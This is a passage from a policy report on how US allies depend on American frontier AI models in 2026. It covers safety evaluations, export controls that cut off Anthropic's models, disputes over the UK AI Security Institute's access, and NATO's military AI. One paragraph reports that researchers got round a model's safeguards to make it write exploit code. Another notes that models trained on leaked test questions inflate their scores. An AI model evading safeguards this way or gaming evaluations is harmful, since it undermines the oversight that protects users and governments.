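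The United States sent its Treasury secretary and is not on the Canadian list of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI are not on it either.

Britain's position was similar to its position in September, when it stayed out of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham took part remotely and offered AISI's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Britain is not on the Canadian list, but it can still sign because the text remains open. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also offered her institute's expertise and stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

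Another difference between the official texts is that the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, and the Canadian text does not. Verification would mean checking developers' claims, which would matter to any government that could not test a model itself.

CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology researcher at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. The call is voluntary, and the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. It also leaves standards to "competent national authorities", so even a signatory that kept every promise would decide alone what to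 do about a dangerous model.

| Arrangement | Methods | Results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation network | Agreed guide to automated tests | Lessons from joint tests of released models | National |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Joint work on good practice | Exchange of research and information on capabilities | National |
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Joint work on compatible standards | Exchange, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | National |
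| Paris call, November 2026 | Common framework promised | Public repository promised | National |

### What AISI and the European Commission can require

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. AISI also cannot order a developer to fix a weakness, but developers have often acted on its findings. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. This arrangement works as long as developers want the advice and Washington does not object. Washington did object for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

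The European Commission is in a very different position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, in roughly these steps:

1. The Commission asks a developer for documents and information.
2. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
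3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

These powers go well beyond those of any other member of the evaluation network. But the AI Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval, so a European evaluation may come after the model is in use. AISI often sees a model earlier, with the developer's consent. The Commission would also have to use its powers against American companies, and Leicht doubts whether it would do so under pressure from Washington.

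### Whether other allies could rely on a European finding

If the Commission found that a model helped novices build biological weapons, the finding would have no legal force in Canada or Australia, but both would have good reason to take notice. Ministers elsewhere would also find it hard to ignore a public order to withdraw the model from Europe.

Other allies could go further and pass laws that let them rely on European findings. Britain's medicines regulator can already rely on approvals from the EU, the United States, Japan and several other places when it assesses a drug, though it can still refuse the product. A similar law for AI could let a government restrict a model based on a European evaluation without repeating it. The government would first need a domestic power to restrict models, which most allies lack.

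A European finding's usefulness to Australia would depend on what the Commission had examined. If it fined a developer for poor documentation, Australia would learn little about whether the model could attack its power grid. A developer might also sell a model with stronger safeguards in Europe than elsewhere, in which case an accurate European evaluation would be misleading about the version sold in Australia.

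The quality of the work should be easier to judge. The network's guide points out that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. An institute in Tokyo with access to the same model and tests could therefore repeat part of an evaluation before relying on it.

The Commission may not be free to send the details. The AI Act lets it share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality agreement with it. AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear whether it would qualify. Sharing in the other direction could be riskier for Britain. A developer that lets AISI look for weaknesses before release might stop doing so if AISI passed its findings to an authority that could fine the developer for them.

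### The case for a single shared evaluation

Few people can test a frontier model well, and governments pay them less than developers do. AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, and was the only body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos to judge its safety. Most allies could not build an equivalent for many years, so without a shared evaluation they would often have none before a model's release.

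A shared evaluation would also save developers from repeating the same work. If ten governments each wanted two weeks with a new model, a company would have to support ten teams or refuse some of the governments. CEPA warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping tests. A developer could also exploit the differences by publicising the most favourable result.

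The multilingual exercise suggests how institutes might divide the work. One could test a model for cyberattack risks and another for biological risks, while each checked the model in its own languages. Each institute would then need fewer specialists.

### The case against it

Some of the most important tests rely on classified information. A tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one is right. The United States cannot lawfully share that knowledge with most allies, and its new process for measuring cyber capabilities is also classified. An evaluation open to ten governments would have to leave these tests out, or the other governments would have to accept the American results without seeing how the United States reached them.

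Belfield's worry about espionage in a joint project applies to shared evaluations too. A leaked report could show criminals how to get round a model's safeguards. A developer might also train a model on leaked test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the model's score. The Canadian institute favours openness in general but would withhold sensitive biological and cyber data and details of successful attacks on safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute. Withholding this information protects the tests but makes it harder for other countries to check them.

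A single evaluation would remove a safeguard against error. Suppose any one institute has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If two institutes work independently, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent. If they use the same prompts and software, they may both miss it for the same reason, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

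This objection applies more strongly to shared tests than to a shared reporting format, because two institutes can report results in the same format and still look for different weaknesses. Some duplication is justified when a mistake could have serious consequences, though ten separate evaluations of every model would be excessive.

Governments may also disagree about how to act on a result. Suppose every institute accepts that a model can break into an older hospital network in three attempts out of ten. A country that has replaced its old systems might allow the release, while one that still depends on them might want a six-month delay. More testing would not settle that disagreement, because the two countries face different risks. They could share the whole evaluation and still have good reason to decide separately on the release.

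## Whether allies can rely on access granted by Washington

Allies need access to an American model before they can test it together or use it in their hospitals. In 2026 US officials restricted that access by sending a formal letter to one developer, making informal requests to others and, reportedly, vetting lists of users. Some of the restrictions lasted only weeks, but allies had little warning.

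### The executive order of 2 June

By May, European governments were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The US administration had not yet settled its own role. Its officials had to retract a colleague's suggestion that safety reviews might work like an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed an order nearly identical to the one President Trump signed on 2 June.

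Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA director decides which models the voluntary testing process covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that receive a covered model after the government has examined it.

The order does not mention allied governments. An allied bank or testing institute could become a trusted partner, but it has no right to be considered, and even if chosen it would get access after the US government.

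### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group that used it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the rule took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

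The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar point in an open letter. The government's account comes partly from an unnamed White House official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

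In a second letter on 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a French power company could not. Fable 5 remained subject to export controls.

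The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced this, it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its international partners. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's order four weeks earlier had authorised no system of prior approval.

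Anthropic added a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. The announcement included no similar promise to allied governments.

### Why lawyers called the controls new

The Commerce Department acted without publishing a rule by using an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department claimed authority under a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

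Mayer Brown, a law firm, explained why this use of the powers was new:

- **The model.** The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have covered model weights.
- **Remote use.** A person who uses a model over the internet receives answers but not the weights or source code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
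- **The users.** The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. A Canadian nurse needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did.

One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive and was still seeking a ruling when the department lifted the controls. The weakness of the government's legal case therefore gives an ally little protection, because a developer that fears penalties will obey at once, while a court may take months to decide whether it had to.

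Congress had to pass the McMahon Act in 1946 to end Britain's access to American atomic secrets, but in 2026 a cabinet secretary ended foreign access to two AI models with a letter. He could restore access just as easily, so both the loss and the recovery were quick.

### How allies reacted

The British government avoided criticising the United States publicly. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government was in touch with Washington but would not comment on American export decisions, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had tested both models before their release, but the shutdown still affected British users.

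Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said in the debate that Britain could train its own model for millions of pounds rather than billions. A model that cheap might serve as a backup for some tasks, but it would probably not match Mythos 5. The minister preferred to build up technologies that other countries need, and cited £1.6 billion of public investment, most of it for AI hardware.

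The European Commission was more direct, calling security a shared problem and saying that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times article. Politicians outside government went further. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off.

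The EU's plan for technological sovereignty and Canada's new AI strategy both promised to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but work on both began before the controls. Better evidence of a change came in August, when the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to advanced models.

Allied complaints may have had little effect on Washington. Anthropic's account of how the controls ended describes technical work with US officials and Amazon and mentions no allied objection.

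### Who approves the lists of users

In late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. A source told Axios about the request, which *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes as the first of its kind before a launch. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

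CNBC reported in July that the government would also have to approve the lists of organisations allowed to use the most powerful cyber models through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. CNBC's sources were two unnamed people, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government gave "approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary.

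Anthropic had lost its two newest models for 18 days, so it had good reason to treat the June order's invitation to choose partners jointly with the government as an instruction.

If CNBC's sources are right, a German bank that wants a cyber model must satisfy US officials as well as the developer. Officials could then refuse one country's companies without cutting off everyone else. In the language of weaponized interdependence, that would make the lists a more precise chokepoint than the June controls. A refused bank would also struggle to find out why, because the White House has not published its testing framework. Groups from the American left and right asked for the framework's release in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

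### The dispute over AISI's access

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved US organisations. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

AISI was well equipped to test the model. It has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

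AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller official account in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, and AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. De Zoete wrote that AISI's relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On this account, AISI could miss one model and still follow the main advances, as long as the missed model was not itself one of them.

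Later in September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior American official and one other person, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Publicly, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the developers.

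Press coverage on 25 September gave different impressions of how severe the request was. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) described a request to withhold the models, while *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) emphasised that American testers wanted to go first. The senior official told Politico that this was American policy "with every new frontier model" and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners.

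According to that account, the White House wanted a delay rather than a ban, but a delay can still prevent testing before release. If American officials take 30 days to examine a model and the developer releases it the next day, AISI has no time to find weaknesses before the public gets the model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that British ministers were meanwhile preparing to call for international AI regulation.

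The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". His statement supports the Telegraph's report but does not fully confirm it, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the only model he named is Google's.

Narayan credited conversations with the US government for AISI's access to the latest models, according to The Indian Express. Britain seems to have resolved the problem within weeks, which is some evidence that an ally benefits from staying close to Washington. But those close ties had not prevented the problem, and Narayan said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

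### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In the same month as the reported request about AISI, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed a mechanism for AI emergencies with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. Each government would use it to notify the other of serious incidents, so that an accident or misunderstanding did not become a security crisis. The mechanism was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials.

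Bessent planned to use the November meetings of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen to advance the work on warnings and shared testing methods. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet there on 19 November. VOA's account of the preparations describes no allied role. The San Francisco Declaration, signed days earlier, gave America's partners no part in the talks with China.

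Allies would benefit from a working channel between Washington and Beijing, because they could suffer if either government mistook an AI accident for an attack. But unless Washington also agreed to warn its allies, Beijing might hear of an American incident before London or Tokyo did.

Sharing ways to test a model is less sensitive than sharing the model itself, so such an agreement would not give China the access that AISI wanted. But if the two largest AI powers settled on common tests, allied institutes such as AISI would have to choose between adopting tests they had not helped to write and producing results that were harder to compare.

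### When a fallback pays for itself

An ally can prepare for another shutdown by keeping a weaker model on its own computers. Suppose this fallback would cost a health ministry 10 units of money a year and would save it 30 over a full year without access to American models. The fallback then pays for itself only if the ministry loses access for more than a third of the year, or about 122 days.

The June controls lasted 18 days, or 5 per cent of a year. A fallback would have been worth about 1.5 over that time, far less than it cost. If the ministry expected nothing worse, it should not pay for a fallback.

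But this assumes that every day without access does the same harm. If access were lost during a cyberattack on hospitals, when staff need AI to find and repair weaknesses, each day without it might do ten times the usual harm. The same 18 days would then do as much harm as 180 ordinary days, and the fallback would be worth more than it costs.

| Access lost during the year | Value of the fallback | Value minus cost |
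|---|---|---|
| 18 ordinary days | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 122 ordinary days | 10.0 | 0 |
| 18 days in a crisis, at ten times the usual harm | 14.8 | +4.8 |

For an 18-day loss of access, the fallback breaks even when each day does nearly seven times the usual harm. If the ministry expects such a loss only one year in four, the fallback in the last row is worth an average of 3.7 a year, and the ministry should not buy it. Each day would have to do about 27 times the usual harm for the fallback to break even.

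Allies may be more likely to lose access during a crisis than at other times. Washington is most likely to restrict a model when it fears a cyberattack, which is also when allied defenders need the model most. A government that wanted concessions from an ally would also get more by cutting off access during an emergency.

Washington might make an exception for an ally under attack. In June it exempted some defenders of critical infrastructure, but the exemption took two weeks to grant and covered only US organisations.

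If four allies split the cost equally, each would pay 2.5 a year and break even after about 30 days without access. They could easily share the work of choosing, adapting and testing a model. Sharing the computers would be harder. Every ally lost access at once in June, so a reserve large enough for one country at a time would have had to serve all four.

A fallback's value also depends on how good a model the ally can get without Washington's permission. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July. That is weak evidence that it could do a hospital's work, and some governments would not want to depend on a Chinese model in a crisis. Still, a fallback becomes more valuable as such models improve.

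A fallback would not have helped AISI in September, because the institute wanted to know whether Mythos 5.1 was dangerous and could not have learned that by testing another model. The nearest substitute would have been the results of the American government's own tests, which Washington would have had to agree to share.

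## Whether allies would share decisions on military AI

Armed forces that use American AI could lose access to it, just as hospitals could, and they also have to decide what the AI may do. Allied governments already buy some military AI together and have agreed on general principles for using it, but each still decides what its own forces may do with it.

### Who controls the software

In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for the headquarters that runs its military operations. Maven combines data from satellites, radar and other sensors, and uses AI to help officers plan operations and choose targets. The purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, among the fastest in NATO's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by NCIA, NATO's communications and information agency. Breaking Defense's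 *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the allies were arguing over tariffs and Ukraine at the time.

NATO did not disclose the price. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) repeats a Euronews report that it was €480 million. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) says the US Army gave Palantir a $480 million Maven contract in 2024, so the Euronews figure may come from confusing the two deals.

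NATO's Maven Smart System reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026 and can now run on NATO's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the project, says that NATO owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. A Palantir employee said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that NATO also owns the software. This probably means that NATO owns its copy and whatever its staff build with it, since Palantir sells a similar product to the US military.

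NATO can change parts of Maven without Palantir's help. By mid-2026, NATO staff had built nearly 50 applications inside the system, and they can choose which AI models it runs, including models from the French company Mistral. But Palantir supplies the underlying software, so NATO would need its engineers for deeper changes.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) cautions that no independent technical review has confirmed this. The claim is plausible for software on NATO's own servers, but it covers only a sudden shutdown. If the US government made Palantir stop sending updates, Maven would probably keep working for some time, but with unrepaired security flaws.

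NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven does not require members to use it in their own forces. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden use Palantir's technology, while France and Germany have reservations. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia* suggests this is why NATO left Palantir's name out of its announcement. A German vice admiral ruled out giving industry staff access to German military data, and France is testing its own system, Arcadia. Even in the Netherlands, the lower house of parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years.

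In July 2026, NATO's leaders announced in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* that the allies were developing a "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models. That sentence of the declaration does not specify who would choose the models or run the cloud.

AUKUS, the partnership through which Britain and the United States are helping Australia obtain nuclear-powered submarines, also covers joint work on AI. In April 2023 the three countries tested drones and ground vehicles together in southern England. They swapped AI models between their drones and retrained the models in flight to recognise new targets. They later announced that their maritime patrol aircraft would use common algorithms to analyse sonar data from all three countries.

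If Australia holds a copy of an AUKUS model and can retrain it, the United States and the United Kingdom cannot easily switch that copy off. The governments' announcements of AUKUS AI projects did not explain who owns an improved version of a model. In 2024 the United States dropped its licence requirements for much of its defence trade with Australia and the United Kingdom, but it could still restrict what they pass on to anyone else.

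The newest of these arrangements is the least developed. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, commits the two governments to look for opportunities to develop, test and use military AI together. It creates no legal obligations and does not settle who would own, change or switch off the software.

The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* announced that the Royal Navy would use Arondite's software to connect its commandos' sensors and drones, and that Norwegian units could test it too. If Norway adopted the software, Arondite, a private British company, would presumably own the code, and Norway would depend on Britain in a small way, much as both countries depend on the United States. Britain and Norway share far more in shipbuilding, where their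 Lunna House Agreement of December 2025 provides for a joint fleet of anti-submarine frigates with shared maintenance, according to RUSI.

Britain has similar plans with Germany, but Calea Europeană's *Marea Britanie și Germania intenționează să dezvolte împreună sisteme* reports that officials will not meet to settle the details until spring 2027. Britain's agreement with Ukraine offers more in the short term. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* says the agreement makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to a Ukrainian database of battlefield images for training AI. Ukraine has no frontier developer, but it can ask for help in return for data that nobody else can collect.

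### Limits on use

Governments have agreed on several sets of principles for military AI. Three of them matter most to American allies.

| Text | States that accepted it | US position |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles of responsible use, 2021 | All NATO members | Accepted |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | 47 by November 2023 | Sponsor |
| REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse |

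NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and reducing bias. Governability includes being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO calls the principles a baseline and says they do not override national commitments. Two allies could therefore accept the principle of human responsibility but apply it differently. One might require an officer to approve every target, while the other might require approval only for the type of target and the area.

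NATO updated its AI strategy in 2024, with plans for shared testing facilities and a recommended baseline of good practice. It also has a Data and AI Review Board, where allies work on putting the principles into practice. NATO describes its role on autonomous systems as providing a place for allies to consult and exchange good practice. These arrangements reach the third step of the ladder, where allies share standards but make their own decisions.

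The Political Declaration is a non-binding American initiative. It calls for a responsible human chain of command and for measures to reduce accidents and bias, according to the text reprinted in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported 47 endorsements, but that count dates from the Biden administration, so it is weak evidence of how strongly Washington supports the declaration now.

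Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The United States endorsed the results of the first two but not the third, held in Spain in February 2026. China did not endorse the third either. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first. By July, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, still well below the more than 60 that endorsed the 2024 text.

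Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list of states that have endorsed a text on military AI. The other eight include Poland, the three Baltic states and the United States, the alliance's strongest member.

REAIM (2026) recommends that governments test AI systems before use, keep records of how they work and make individual officers responsible for decisions. It invites states to share information about their policies and legal reviews, but only voluntarily and where national security allows.

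An international expert commission had recommended measures including a permanent forum for discussion and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final document left out both, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). China had already refused to endorse REAIM's 2024 text, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security.

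None of the three texts gives one state a vote on another's weapons. If France thought an American targeting system broke NATO's principles, it could raise the matter with the other allies and keep its own forces from using the system, but it would have no procedure for making the United States stop using it.

### Whose limits bind an ally that uses an American model

An ally that uses an American model has to obey its own law and may also have to accept conditions from the developer or the US government. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such conditions. The Pentagon, which had been using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

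On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were split.

Allies had no part in the dispute, but either result could have affected them. If Anthropic had given in, American forces fighting beside them might have used Claude in weapons that allied laws forbade. Because it refused, an allied force that had built its systems around Claude to match the Americans would have seen the Americans switch to something else.

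Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered people in the United States and would not have protected Canadians or Germans. Allied governments therefore can't assume that a developer's limits will protect their own citizens, even when those limits are strict enough to cause a dispute with the Pentagon.

If the Norwegian army bought a model directly from an American developer, Norwegian law, the developer's contract and any American export conditions would all apply, and each could forbid a use that the other two allowed. Norway would control only its own law. It could try to negotiate the contract, as the Pentagon did, but Norway is a much smaller customer.

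Norway's contract with the developer would not apply if American officers used a model without such limits to produce a list of targets and sent it to Norwegian pilots. Norway could still refuse to attack the targets, but it would need to know how the Americans had chosen them.

An ally has more control over models that anyone can download, though their licences can contain conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use until 2024, when the company made an exception for the United States and its Five Eyes partners. Meta extended the exception to NATO and several other allies in 2025. The company cannot remotely change a copy that NATO keeps on its own servers, but it can attach different conditions to the next version.

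### What happened when governments withdrew support

Three earlier cases suggest what would happen if a government withdrew from a shared AI system or cut off an ally that relied on it.

NATO allies jointly own a fleet of AWACS radar planes, based in Germany, with crews from many member countries. In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. It did not block NATO's decision to take over the operation, but it withdrew its crews from AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. The German parliament then approved up to 300 personnel for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which relieved the other allies there.

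Germany could have used its veto to keep NATO out of Libya. Once it had let the mission begin, it could not ground the jointly owned planes, and the other owners could not make German crews fly them. NATO flew the missions with other crews, which was possible because enough other people knew how to do the Germans' jobs.

An ally that withdrew its staff from a shared AI system would cause less disruption than Germany did, because a few people can run such a system. Eight people ran NATO's Maven project, while more than 10,000 used the system. The ally could cause more disruption by withdrawing its data, especially if its radars covered a border that no other radars did.

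Allied governments own their F-35 fighters and decide when to fly them, but they depend on the United States, which controls the source code. Pilots also rely on mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. Several partners, including Britain, Australia, Norway and Italy, prepare their files at laboratories on an American air base in Florida.

The Pentagon has denied that the F-35 has a kill switch, and Palantir has denied that Maven has one. An ally cut off from American support could still fly its F-35s, but it would struggle to prepare them for new threats and would eventually run out of spare parts. Turkey had been a partner in the programme since 2002 and made parts for the aircraft, yet the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying Russian air defences. This is a warning for Belfield's proposed AI partnership, which is modelled on the F-35 programme,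 because even a paying partner could not stop its own expulsion.

In the third case, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early March 2025, after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in public at the White House. The American company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from satellite images provided through a US government programme. The United States resumed sharing intelligence about a week later, after Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal.

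The pause shows how quickly the United States can stop sharing intelligence and how soon a government under attack may change its position. Ukraine kept its weapons and computers throughout, but these did not replace the missing intelligence. Because Ukraine is not a treaty ally, the pause does not prove that Washington would treat a NATO member the same way.

A similar worry returned in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service provided by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk wrote that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on its use. Trump replied that he was not responsible. According to Exame, accounts of the cause conflict, and a political motive is only suspected.

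The Ukrainian case is more worrying for Maven than the F-35 is. NATO may well be able to run the software without Palantir, but much of its best intelligence comes from American satellites and agencies. If the United States withheld it, Maven would still work but would have much less to analyse.

### Why faster targeting makes consultation harder

Governments that send forces on a joint operation often attach national caveats, which limit what those forces may do. Germany, for example, kept most of its troops in Afghanistan in the north, away from the heaviest fighting in the south. Allied commanders complained about such limits because they had to remember which troops could go where. But caveats let a government join an operation it only partly supported. Allies have kept the freedom to set them since the plan for a common European army failed in 1954.

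In an air campaign, a government may also place a "red card holder" in the operations centre. This officer checks the targets assigned to the country's aircraft and can refuse any that its rules prohibit, but cannot stop another ally from attacking the same target.

AI gives these officers less time. Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* says Maven can cut work that once took many hours to a few minutes. According to reports cited by AFCEA, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds.

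If one country had to check 1,000 targets in a day at ten minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours and require seven officers on duty at all times. A large air force could manage this. Consulting other governments would be much harder, because more staff would not give a defence minister in Lisbon or Ottawa time to discuss a target every minute and a half.

The Iranian figure may exaggerate the problem, because armed forces usually choose many of the targets for the first day of a war well in advance. Allies could review an airfield or a command bunker weeks before anyone attacked it. They would have the least time to review a target such as a mobile missile launcher, which might leave within minutes, and faster AI is most useful to a commander against such targets.

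Speed can also weaken a caveat without anyone breaking it. A red card holder who has to check a target in 30 seconds may simply accept the system's recommendation. The government would keep its formal right to refuse but would no longer judge each target.

### Agreeing the rules beforehand

Governments that want both speed and a say can agree on the rules before an operation starts. NATO already does this for conventional operations, since its members approve the rules of engagement by consensus and commanders then act within them. For an AI targeting system, the process might work like this:

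1. The allies agree by consensus that the system may propose only military vehicles inside a defined area, and that an officer must confirm each one.
2. Each government adds its caveats. One might not allow its satellite images to support attacks, and another might not let its aircraft strike near towns.
3. The software applies these limits automatically, so an officer never sees an image or a task that a government has ruled out.
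4. Officers approve or reject each proposal without asking their capitals.
5. Governments review the records every week and can withdraw their data or aircraft if the rules are not working.

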